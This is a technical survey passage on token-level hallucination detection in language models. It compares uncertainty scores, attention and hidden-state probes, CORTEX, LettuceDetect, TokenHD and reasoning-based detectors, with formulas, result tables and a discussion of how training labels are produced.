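### Which scores find the false entities

Yeh and colleagues compared five uncertainty scores on HalluEntity, their dataset of 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies. Each of 17 open models, rather than ChatGPT itself, computed a probability for every token. A model used this way is an observer model, and its probabilities are only indirect evidence of whether ChatGPT was uncertain when it generated the text.

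Two of the scores are entropy and likelihood (the negative log-probability of the token). The other three are meant to correct for uncertainty unrelated to truth.

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva and colleagues developed for scoring claims, addresses the problem that a sentence can continue in many correct ways. It considers the ten most likely alternatives to a token and asks a second model how each relates in meaning to the original:

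CCPᵢ = −log (probability of alternatives that mean the same / probability of alternatives that mean the same or contradict it)

Suppose a model has written "She was born in" and assigns a probability of 0.2 to "1941", 0.1 to "1942", and the remaining 0.7 to towns and months. The likelihood score of "1941" is −log 0.2, or 1.61. CCP drops the towns and months because they don't contradict the year, so its score is −log (0.2 / 0.3), or 0.41.

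SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) multiplies the likelihood score by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed. Focus gives a score only to keywords such as names and nouns, and adjusts the probabilities for how common each word is. It also passes uncertainty on through attention:

scoreᵢ = hᵢ + 0.9 · Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · scoreⱼ, over all earlier tokens j

Here hᵢ combines the likelihood and entropy of token i, and aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. A club's name can get a high score because the model attended to a doubtful word before it.

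The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B as the observer. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would score 0.15 because 15% of the units are hallucinated. Precision and recall are given at the threshold with the best F1.

| Score | AUC | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
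| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Likelihood and entropy are barely better than guessing, and CCP reaches its best F1 by flagging everything. Focus is clearly the best, but in an average biography it would flag about 31 of the 120 units, and 19 of those flags would be false. Part of its lead comes from the keyword filter, which sets the scores of words like "is" and "to" to zero. The labels include these words, but they are rarely hallucinated, so the filter improves accuracy without helping to distinguish true names from false ones.

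The choice of observer mattered less than the choice of score. Larger models usually improved results by less than 0.01. *HalluEntity* (2025), the journal version of Yeh and colleagues' study, also groups the biographies by hallucination rate. In the 54 biographies with a rate below 10%, every method's best F1 was only about 0.2.

Likelihood produces most of its false alarms in the first words of a sentence, where many openings are possible, and misses more hallucinations towards the end, where they are more common. In a sentence about the footballer Fernandinho, it gave a high score to "Fernandinho began" and a low score to the false detail "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Focus caught this error by linking it to the earlier words "Ukrainian club", but it also flags accurate names, such as the film title "A Bronx Tale". SAR can miss false names. It gave "Santa Cruz" a low score because removing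 either "Santa" or "Cruz" hardly changes the sentence.

Obeso and colleagues got better results from the same basic scores, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.76 on long answers. They used the writing model's own probabilities, scored only entities, and took the highest token score, whereas Yeh and colleagues took the average. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so the figure of 0.57 may not be the limit of what entropy can do. Still, neither study found that probabilities alone locate false entities reliably.

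### Attention to the source and to the model's own text

When the prompt contains a source document, attention offers a more specific signal than probability. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared how much a model attends to the source with how much it attends to what it has written so far. For each attention head, they computed the lookback ratio:

LR = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new))

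A(source) is the average attention weight on the prompt tokens, and A(new) is the average on the answer tokens generated so far. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each generation step yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the span was correct.

Because the ratio uses averages, it also depends on length. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on a source of 1,000 tokens and 20% on the 50 tokens written so far. The averages per token are 0.0008 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.17. Once 200 tokens have been written, the same 80–20 split gives a ratio of 0.44. The ratio can therefore rise during a long answer even though the head's behavior hasn't changed.

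GPT-4o labelled the training data of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied passages. The table compares the AUC of the lookback ratios with that of a classifier on the hidden states of layer 28. The first number in each cell is for training on questions and the second for training on summaries.

| Input | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | 8-token windows, same task | 8-token windows, other task |
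|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.66 |

The columns for marked spans use text already divided into correct and hallucinated pieces. That division isn't available during generation, so the windows are the more realistic test. On windows, hidden states score much higher on the task they were trained on, and lookback ratios score higher on a new one. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the hidden-state classifier. But the lookback ratios' AUC of 0.66 on the new task is also weak, and a company that only summarizes news would do better with hidden states.

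For some heads, more attention to the source predicted a correct span, while for others more attention to the model's own text did. Attention to the model's own words is therefore also an incomplete explanation of hallucination. A classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries had an AUC of 0.83 with the 100 most useful heads of both kinds together, compared with about 0.75 with the 100 best of either kind alone. Chuang and colleagues suspect that heads of the second kind keep the answer consistent with itself.

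Later work also uses attention to detect hallucinations, though the details differ. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models, still describes the lookback ratio as a predictor of grounded hallucinations. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) found that a small subset of heads carries most of the signal in Llama-3.1-70B, but that the signal is spread widely in Llama-2-7B. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) applies a similar method to models that describe images. It splits each head's attention among four sources and measures how far a token departs from the usual pattern of faithful tokens. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha et al., 2026) found that tokens in hallucinated answers attend too much to themselves or gather information too diffusely from earlier tokens, especially in the last layer. That study classified whole answers, so it doesn't show that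 these patterns can locate an error.

### Copying from the source and recalling from memory

A model can attend to the right passage without using it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system adds relevant documents to the prompt, but the model may still write something else from memory. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) measured the influence of the documents and of the model's memory separately in *ReDeEP*.

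Copying heads are attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each copying head, the external context score is the cosine similarity between the current token's hidden state and the average final hidden state of the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention. A high score means that the model is writing something similar to the source text the head attended to.

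The parametric knowledge score concerns the feed-forward networks, which researchers believe hold much of the knowledge from training. It converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities before and after such a network and measures how much they differ. The hallucination score of a token t is then

score(t) = α · Σ knowledge scores − β · Σ context scores

with the sums running over selected late layers and selected copying heads. The selection and the weights α and β come from labelled data.

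In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. When Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads or amplified the selected feed-forward networks, truthful answers became less likely than when they made the same changes to other heads and layers. This supports a causal role for both components. Their analysis suggests that the copying heads usually attend to the right passage and that the information gets lost later. If so, a detector that uses only attention weights will miss many of these errors.

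Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers in which people marked the hallucinations. They averaged ReDeEP's token scores over each answer and used the average to predict whether the answer contained a hallucination. The AUCs were 0.73, 0.82 and 0.75 on three Llama models, between 0.004 and 0.04 above the best competing method on each. Perplexity's AUC on Llama-2-7B was 0.51. Because the experiment tested only whole answers, it doesn't show that high token scores fall on the hallucinated words.

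### CORTEX: reading the answer with and without the source

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, test the source's influence more directly by taking the source away. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the question and the retrieved documents before it and once with the question alone. The words of the answer are the same both times, so any change in their hidden states comes from the documents. For each token, the detector computes

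Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

using the last layer. If a document gives the opening year of a bridge, it should affect how the model represents that year in the answer. If it never mentions the designer, it should affect an invented designer's name less, or less coherently.

A token can also depend on the documents indirectly. Suppose an answer states that the bridge opened in 1931 and later adds that it is over 90 years old. The "90" follows from the earlier sentence, so the documents may change its hidden state very little. To avoid flagging such tokens, Furumai and colleagues compute how much the documents changed the earlier answer tokens that the current one attends to, and subtract it:

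cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · Δhⱼ, over all earlier answer tokens j

A small neural network takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ as input and returns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. The network learns from token labels, so CORTEX needs more supervision than is ideal under the second view. CORTEX also uses hidden states, as in the first view, but it shares the second view's idea that a hallucination shows in how the answer relates to its source.

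#### Smoothing the scores over spans

People mark hallucinations as continuous spans, while raw token scores jump up and down. CORTEX therefore assumes that each token has a hidden label zᵢ, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for faithful, and that neighboring labels agree with probability p. A sequence of labels gets the weight

∏ᵢ φ(zᵢ) · ∏ᵢ ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁)

where φ is sᵢ for label 1 and 1 − sᵢ for label 0, and ρ is p if two neighbors agree and 1 − p if they don't. The smoothed score of a token is the total weight of all sequences that label it 1, divided by the total weight of all sequences. The forward–backward algorithm computes this without listing every sequence.

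With p = 0.9, if three consecutive tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the middle score rises from 0.4 to 0.93. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the middle score drops from 0.8 to 0.16.

For token-level detection, Furumai and colleagues set p to 0.993, which corresponds to a label change every 143 tokens on average. This suits hallucinations that span whole sentences. But if a single wrong token scores 0.9 in a long passage where everything else scores 0.1, this setting reduces its score to less than 0.001. A wrong year in an otherwise faithful paragraph could therefore go undetected. Furumai and colleagues also show a case in which smoothing merges several separate errors into one long span.

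#### Results

CORTEX was tested on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on HalluRAG. GPT-4o had labelled HalluRAG by sentence, so every token in a hallucinated sentence counts as hallucinated. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B were each used as the reading model. With smoothing, CORTEX had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on RAGTruth and 0.82 to 0.84 on HalluRAG. Each token's negative log-probability, again from a model that only read the text, had AUCs of 0.47 on RAGTruth and about 0.49 on HalluRAG.

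The strongest competitors were SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states, and RAGLens, which extracts a small set of interpretable features from those states. Both process the answer once, with the documents. The main comparison applies smoothing only to CORTEX, but an appendix applies it to all three methods. The table gives average precision before and after smoothing with p = 0.993.

| Dataset | Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
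|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | SAPLMA | 0.39 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| RAGTruth | RAGLens | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.53 |
| RAGTruth | CORTEX | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| HalluRAG | SAPLMA | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.71 |
| HalluRAG | RAGLens | 0.57 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.56 → 0.74 |
| HalluRAG | CORTEX | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.73 |

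Before smoothing, CORTEX leads in every column. With smoothing applied to all three detectors, it leads by 0.02 to 0.09 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 in the main comparison. On HalluRAG, RAGLens overtakes it with two of the three reading models. Much of CORTEX's advantage in the main comparison therefore came from smoothing, which any token-level detector can use. The remaining lead on RAGTruth matters more because people marked the spans in that dataset.

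Removing parts of CORTEX shows where that gain comes from. With Qwen on RAGTruth, Δh alone had an average precision of 0.47, about the same as RAGLens without smoothing. Adding c, the correction for indirect influence, raised it to 0.53, and smoothing raised it to 0.59. So comparing two readings beat a good single-reading detector only when the correction was added.

*RAGognizer* (2026) attached a token-level detector for RAG to the middle layers of a model two months before CORTEX, which Furumai and colleagues describe as the first designed for RAG, as far as they know. CORTEX can check answers from closed models because a separate open model reads them. It can't run during generation in its present form, because a token's smoothed score depends on the tokens after it.

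### No source, or no doubt

CORTEX, ReDeEP and the lookback ratio all need a document to compare the answer with. When they have one, they measure something close to the definition of a grounded hallucination, so they also share that definition's limits. In one example, CORTEX flagged sensible advice because the documents didn't contain it. Furumai and colleagues consider this correct for a customer-service system that must stick to approved documents, but a drawback for a general assistant.

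Without a source, methods based on the second view have to rely mainly on uncertainty, and a model can be wrong without being uncertain. If it has learned a false fact or a misleading association from its training data, it may give the wrong name a probability near 1, so entropy and perplexity are low. Sampling several answers and comparing them doesn't help either, because the model may repeat the same wrong answer every time, as *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes of one such method.

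Defenders of this view reply that a confident output can hide disagreement inside the model. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, argue that a recalled fact stays stable as it passes through the middle third of the layers, while an invented one keeps changing. They average a span's hidden states at each of these layers and measure the cosine distance from one layer to the next. This needs no labels. They used the average distance D to choose among candidate spans S, preferring the one with the highest value of

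log P(S) · (1 + α · D(S))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 points over ordinary decoding. That is indirect evidence that D carries information about truth, though nobody has tested it as a detector on long answers. The formula also gives little help with confident errors. When P(S) is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the penalty nearly vanishes however much the layers disagree.

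## Third view: a separate model should read the text

A model that has learned a false fact can write it without any sign of uncertainty. According to the third view, a second model should therefore detect hallucinations by comparing the answer's text with a source document or with its own knowledge, without using the first model's confidence.

A separate reader also has practical advantages. It needs only the text, and many companies sell access to a model without releasing its hidden states or attention weights. It can stay in place when a company switches generators, which would make a probe inside the old one useless. Engineers can improve or replace the reader without touching the generator, so they don't risk making its answers worse, as the LoRA probe did. The reader can also take in the source and the whole answer at once.

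### Classifying tokens with an encoder

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, use an encoder, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it. In an encoder, unlike in the generating models described so far, each token also attends to later tokens. The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, about a twentieth of Llama-3.1-8B, and works in four steps:

1. It joins the source document, the question and the answer into one sequence of at most 4,096 tokens, with markers between the parts.
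2. The encoder computes a vector for every token from the whole sequence.
3. A classifier turns the vector of each answer token into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. Neighboring tokens with a probability above 0.5 become one span.

Kovács and Recski trained the encoder on RAGTruth, a dataset of 18,000 answers from six models in which people marked the hallucinated spans. Only the answer tokens count towards the training loss. In one answer about quartiles, a model wrote "the highest 75%", although in the source the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The annotators marked "highest 75%". When the encoder scores "highest", it has already read the "75%" that follows, so it can flag both words.

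On RAGTruth's test answers, LettuceDetect had an F1 of 0.589, measured by the character overlap between the spans it flagged and those annotators marked. Precision was 0.649 and recall 0.540, so about a third of the text it flagged was not hallucinated, and it missed nearly half of the hallucinated text. Its F1 was highest on answers to questions (0.644) and lowest on news summaries (0.446). For deciding whether an answer contains any hallucination, its F1 was 0.792.

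LettuceDetect was much better at marking spans than larger models at the time. Prompted GPT-4-turbo had a span F1 of 0.283, and a Llama-2-13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth had 0.527. The comparison is approximate because Kovács and Recski had to write their own code to compute the metric. On whole answers, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B nearly matched LettuceDetect with an F1 of 0.787, and RAG-HAT, a detector based on Llama-3-8B, did better than both with 0.839. But LettuceDetect is much smaller than either and processes 30 to 60 answers per second on a single GPU. It has since gained support for seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic.

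### Writing the errors out

FAVA, from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), labels each false span with an error type and then edits it, whereas an encoder marks a span without explaining what is wrong with it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) classes FAVA as a generative detector, one that gives its results as marked-up text. FAVA's training spans are synthetic and follow a detailed list of error types. It therefore has the same problem that CH-Wang and colleagues found with probes: inserted errors may differ from the ones models make.

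Ivanov and colleagues trained encoder and generative detectors on the same data, answers in which a model reports the output of a tool such as a currency converter. Two encoders of LettuceDetect's type had average span F1s of 0.647 and 0.655. Small generative models that wrote out the error type and the false spans did better, with 0.761 for an 800-million-parameter model and 0.790 for one with 2 billion. The generative models were larger, and the researchers had inserted many of the errors. Still, the result suggests that access to later tokens doesn't by itself make an encoder the better detector.

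### TokenHD: combining several critics

Min, Pang and colleagues apply the third view to mathematics. They argue that a search engine can often settle a factual claim but can't find a faulty step in a new solution. Their system, TokenHD, trains a small model to score every token of a solution without writing out any reasoning. Most of their effort goes into producing labels cheaply.

GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem. Four critic models then read each solution and copied out the false fragments. Two were open models, R1-Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, and two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Critics often changed a formula or a line break while copying, so only 64% of their fragments matched the solution exactly, and only 27% of R1-Qwen3-8B's did. To repair this, o4-mini looked for the passage each fragment came from, and a program accepted its suggestion only if it appeared word for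 word in the solution. After up to three rounds, 98% of the fragments matched.

Each critic reviewed a solution several times. If aᵢₖ is the share of critic k's reviews that flagged token i, the token's label is

aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · aᵢₖ, with the weights wₖ adding up to 1

Min, Pang and colleagues chose the weights that brought these labels closest to those of two stronger and more expensive models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small set of solutions. The weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B. A token that o4-mini always flags and the other two never flag therefore gets a label of 0.60, while a token that the other two always flag and o4-mini never does gets 0.39.

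With equal weights, the four critics' combined labels had an F1 of 0.602 against the stronger models' labels. Learned weights raised it to 0.782. The two best critics alone reached 0.788 with learned weights, so the weighting helps mainly by reducing the weaker critics' influence. But a detector trained on o4-mini's labels alone did worse than one trained on the weighted combination, which suggests that the other critics catch some errors that o4-mini misses.

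#### A loss for rare errors

Few tokens in a solution are hallucinated, so a detector could achieve a low average loss by giving every token a low score. TokenHD's importance-weighted loss counters this. For a token with label a and predicted score p, it is

ℓ = −[w₊ · a · log p + w₋ · (1 − a) · log(1 − p)]

Here w₊ is the share of tokens whose label is at or below a threshold, and w₋ is the share above it. In a solution of 200 tokens with 10 hallucinated ones, w₊ is 0.95 and w₋ is 0.05. The 10 hallucinated tokens then have a total weight of 9.5, and so do the 190 correct ones. On all four mathematics benchmarks, detectors trained with this loss had a higher F1 than those trained with ordinary cross-entropy, at about the same rate of false flags.

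If the shares are computed separately for each solution, as the notation implies, w₋ is zero for an error-free solution. The formula then has the odd effect of not penalizing the detector for flagging that solution's tokens.

#### Results in mathematics

The detectors are versions of Qwen3, an open model family, trained on about 49,000 solutions. The table gives token-level F1 on solutions with errors, and the share of tokens that each model left unflagged in solutions without errors. The test labels came from GPT-5 and o3.

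| Model | F1, Math-500 | F1, OlympiadBench | Left unflagged, Math-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 0.099 | 0.084 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 0.636 | 0.650 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-1.7B | 0.644 | 0.656 | 98.1% |
| TokenHD-8B | 0.646 | 0.685 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.498 | 98.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.551 | 0.525 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.714 | 0.703 | 99.9% |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B, which has over fifty times as many parameters and helped to label the detector's training data. Part of this lead may come from the detector learning where GPT-5 and o3 begin and end a span, because the weights pulled the training labels towards theirs. QwQ-32B was only prompted, and its F1 falls when it marks an error one clause too wide.

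On Math-500, F1 hardly rises from the smallest detector (0.6B) to the largest (8B), but the largest makes fewer mistakes on correct solutions. In a correct solution of 500 tokens, it would wrongly flag about 6 tokens, compared with about 26 for the smallest. More training data doesn't help much either, since the gains slow after half of the training set. Solution length also makes little difference, as the 8B detector's F1 averaged over seven benchmarks was 0.61 for solutions under 500 tokens and about 0.64 for longer ones.

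TokenHD also did much better than process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The best of these, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.346 on Math-500. But Min, Pang and colleagues had to give every token in a step the same score, which puts these models at a disadvantage on a token-level test.

#### Other subjects and other generators

Although TokenHD-8B was trained only on mathematics, its F1 was 0.655 on graduate-level science questions, 0.659 on physics problems and 0.644 on questions about financial reports. All three involve step-by-step reasoning similar to the training problems. On two programming benchmarks, its F1 dropped to 0.494 and 0.413. Adding code to the training data raised these scores to 0.736 and 0.702 without harming its results in mathematics.

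Training separate detectors and averaging their weights takes fewer resources to cover both subjects, but it worked badly. The averaged model's F1 on Math-500 fell to 0.488, and it wrongly flagged nearly 40% of the tokens in correct solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The detector performed well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but its F1 on Gemini's solutions was 0.414. A second round of training added data that included Gemini solutions, but this raised the score only to 0.425, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. Gemini's errors may be harder for a model of this size to detect.

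Min, Pang and colleagues also used the TokenHD scores to choose among ten new solutions to each problem that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong. A majority vote picked a correct solution 25.8% of the time, and choosing the solution with the lowest average score raised this to 31.8%. The best rule, at 35.2%, compared only the lowest token score in each solution. That rule ignores the suspicious tokens, so its success isn't evidence that TokenHD locates errors.

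In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to correct its solutions. It corrected 16.9% when told only that they were wrong, 19.9% when given the spans TokenHD flagged, and 20.3% when given the reference spans from GPT-5 and o3. TokenHD's spans were thus nearly as useful as the reference spans, though both helped only a little.

### Pointing to the evidence

A separate model with access to the source could also show the user which passage to check. Yamada and Arase (2026) build a detector around this idea in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*. They assume that a hidden word is easy to recover from the source if it is faithful but not if it is invented.

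Their detector replaces one answer token with a mask and gives the encoder the source and the rest of the answer. It then compares the vector m at the masked position with the vector dⱼ of each source token:

c = max cos(m, dⱼ), over all source tokens j

If c is below 0.68, the hidden token counts as hallucinated. The source token with the highest similarity is the evidence. Training requires only RAGTruth's marked spans, not labels showing which source words support which answer words. The loss penalizes faithful spans whose similarity is too low and hallucinated spans whose similarity is too high.

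In one example, the source describes a disability law that applies to employers with four to fifteen employees, but the answer has "twenty or more". The detector's best match for "twenty" was "four", with a similarity of only 0.47, so it flagged "twenty" and pointed to the passage with the correct number. One author checked the evidence for 588 faithful words. For 77% of them, the top match was the exact evidence or was in a relevant sentence.

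As a detector, it catches more hallucinations than LettuceDetect but raises more false alarms. On answers to questions, its recall was 0.827 and its precision was 0.409. This gave it an F1 of 0.548, compared with 0.644 for LettuceDetect. On summaries, its F1 was 0.403 and LettuceDetect's was 0.446.

The detector's recall differed greatly between kinds of error. It caught about 76% to 83% of the text that added unsupported information, but only 16% to 18% of the text that contradicted the source. A contradiction usually has a very similar passage in the source, so the similarity stays high. In one answer, a pharmacists' association urged certain laws that it opposes in the source. The detector matched "urged" to "oppose" with a similarity of 0.79 and passed it as faithful. The tool is supposed to point users to conflicting evidence, but it misses most contradictions, so the disability-law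 example is an exception.

### Reasoning before marking

Checking a claim may take several steps, such as finding the relevant passage, converting a unit and comparing two dates. A token classifier has to do all this in one pass. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write out its reasoning and then list the false spans.

In the researchers' first tests on RAGTruth, asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason gave no advantage when the model had a single attempt. Reasoning helped a great deal when they let the model try up to 100 times and kept the best attempt. The model could thus find the right spans by reasoning but rarely did so on the first try, and reinforcement learning can make this kind of success more frequent.

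For each answer in the training data, the model makes 16 attempts. An attempt's reward R is its span F1, or 1 if the answer has no hallucinations and the model lists none. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all R) / standard deviation of all R

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The trouble is that an empty list is an easy way to earn a full reward on a faithful answer, while slightly wrong boundaries on a hallucinated one cost a lot. The model therefore learned to flag too little.

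Lowering the reward for empty lists doesn't solve this. If half the attempts earn 1 and half earn 0, their advantages are 1 and −1. Cutting the full reward to 0.5 also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Su and colleagues therefore halve the advantages themselves for faithful answers. This raised the 7B model's recall from 0.473 to 0.512 and its average F1 from 0.542 to 0.559. The same model had an F1 of 0.501 after ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning. The improvement from halving is uncertain, because F1 on one of the three tasks had a standard deviation of more than four points.

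A second difficulty is that the model learns nothing from hard examples if every attempt fails. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a larger teacher model during training. When the student model's attempt goes wrong, the teacher identifies the first faulty step and asks a question about it without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. Each extra turn reduces the reward, so the student learns to succeed on its first attempt. After training, the student works without the teacher.

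The table compares span F1 on RAGTruth, using prompts for GPT-5 and o3. The data descriptions are texts about businesses based on structured records.

| Detector | Summaries | Questions | Data descriptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.365 | 0.444 | 0.457 | 0.429 |
| o3 | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.518 |
| Su and colleagues, 14B | 0.576 | 0.548 | 0.626 | 0.583 |
| LettuceDetect, 0.4B | 0.446 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
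| SOPO, 4B | 0.557 | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.633 |

The reasoning detector of Su and colleagues does no better overall than an encoder one thirty-fifth its size. SOPO beats the encoder overall, but its lead comes from summaries and data descriptions, and the two are level on questions. SOPO also generates about 750 tokens for each check. GPT-5's low score is mostly due to poor precision, 0.307 against a recall of 0.711. It flags far more text than the annotators did, though some of that text may contain errors the annotators missed.

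Dong and colleagues also found that answers with exactly one hallucinated span were persistently among the hardest, because the detectors kept flagging correct text around it. This problem matters more than the average score for long answers that are mostly right.

The written reasoning isn't always a reliable explanation either. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, the detector correctly flags "catering services" in a restaurant description. In its reasoning, it repeatedly calls the phrase inconsistent and speculates about a typing error, but never names the part of the data it checked. *RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) found that wrong verdicts by reasoning detectors are strongly associated with reasoning that doesn't refer explicitly to evidence in the source.

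### Reading both ways or left to right

The main objection to this view is that many of these models check the text too late. An encoder computes each token's score from the tokens on both sides, and during generation the later ones don't exist yet. LettuceDetect can run on an unfinished answer, but it was trained only on complete ones, and every new token can change earlier scores. It would also have to process the source again on each run. At 30 to 60 passes a second, checking a 300-token answer after every token would take 5 to 10 seconds of GPU time.

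TokenHD doesn't have this problem. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so a token's score is the same during generation as afterwards, unless training changed how its tokens attend to each other. The F1 figures should therefore hold for a streaming detector too, although Min, Pang and colleagues tested TokenHD only on finished solutions. A small practical obstacle is that the generator and the detector may split words into different tokens, so the detector sometimes has to wait for the end of a word.

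| Design | Example | What a check during generation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | LettuceDetect | A new pass over the source and the answer so far |
| Masked encoder | Yamada and Arase | A separate pass for every token it scores, without the words that follow |
| Left-to-right classifier | TokenHD | One short step per new token |
| Reasoning model | SOPO | Hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so perhaps one check per sentence |

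In the quartile answer, a left-to-right detector can't flag "highest", because the sentence could still continue correctly with "25%", but it can flag "75%" one word later. The encoder is better for highlighting the exact error in a finished text, though a delay of one word hardly matters for stopping the model or warning the reader.

### What a small reader doesn't know

A second objection is that a small reader may not know enough to check an answer without a source. If a much larger model invents the birth year of a little-known referee, a reader with 400 million parameters has probably never learned the right one. It can still compare an answer with a document, and in mathematics the solution itself contains most of what a check requires. Neither LettuceDetect's tests nor TokenHD's include biographies or other long factual answers written from memory.

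Reasoning can't fully make up for missing facts. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) compares prompted detectors with and without reasoning on six tasks. Reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's span F1 from 0.321 to 0.528 on descriptions of structured data, where the evidence is in the prompt, but only from 0.386 to 0.402 on open questions. The gain on summaries was nearly as small, so missing knowledge can't be the only reason for the small gains.

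A reader could look up what it doesn't know. It would then face the same delays as the search-based pipelines.

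## How the token labels are made and how accurate they are

Researchers use token labels to train most detectors and to test all of them, so labelling mistakes affect both what a detector learns and how good it appears to be. If a true birth year is labelled "hallucinated", a detector scores higher for flagging the year than for accepting it.

The four common ways to get the labels differ mainly in where the text comes from and how a word is judged wrong.

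| Method | Text | What decides that a word is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Correct text, altered by a program | A record of what changed | The errors may not resemble those that models make |
| Human annotation | Model answers | People who compare the answer with a source | Expensive, and people disagree about where an error begins and ends |
| Critic votes | Model answers | Several language models | The critics can share a false belief |
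| Web-verified labels | Model answers | A language model with web search | Some true details count as hallucinated, and some false ones get no label |

### Inserted errors

The labels that are easiest to produce come from text that a program has deliberately damaged. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues used this method in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) to train detectors for machine translation and summarization. For translation, they took a correct sentence, removed up to 60% of its words and swapped some others for random ones. BART, a model trained to restore damaged text, filled the gaps without access to the source sentence, so it had to make up some of the content. A program then found the smallest set of edits between the original sentence and the new one, and labelled the words involved as hallucinated.

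If the original is "She bought the house in May" and BART's version is "She purchased the house in June", the program labels both "purchased" and "June" as hallucinated, though only the month is wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes but consider the labels good enough for training.

Their tests against human labels support this for translation. The detectors had F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.42 on the output of two translation systems, where flagging every token would score about 0.31 and 0.20. The results on summaries are much less convincing. F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across four systems, but flagging every token would score between 0.55 and 0.69 because 38% to 53% of the tokens were hallucinated.

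*A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces HaDes, a dataset in which people checked the inserted errors. The encoder BERT replaced words and names in Wikipedia paragraphs, from the third sentence onwards. Judges saw both the original and the altered text and decided whether each replacement changed the facts or made the text incoherent. A synonym such as "purchased" would do neither. Four to six people judged each replacement, and Liu and colleagues kept the 10,954 out of 12,719 on which the judges reached a consensus. The 71,226 judgments cost $0.15 each, about $10,700 in total, or roughly a dollar per label kept.

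The annotators needed the original text for comparison. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues asked annotators to label text that GPT-3 had written freely, with no original, and the annotators had trouble agreeing.

Human checking makes the labels more accurate, but it doesn't make the errors realistic. Liu and colleagues removed many substitutions of one name or date for another from HaDes because they considered them too obvious. But a wrong date is obvious only when compared with the right one, and detectors have to find such errors in long answers. A detector could also predict many of the labels from word type. Over 90% of the named entities left in HaDes are hallucinated, compared with about a third of the verbs, so a detector could do well on names by flagging them all.

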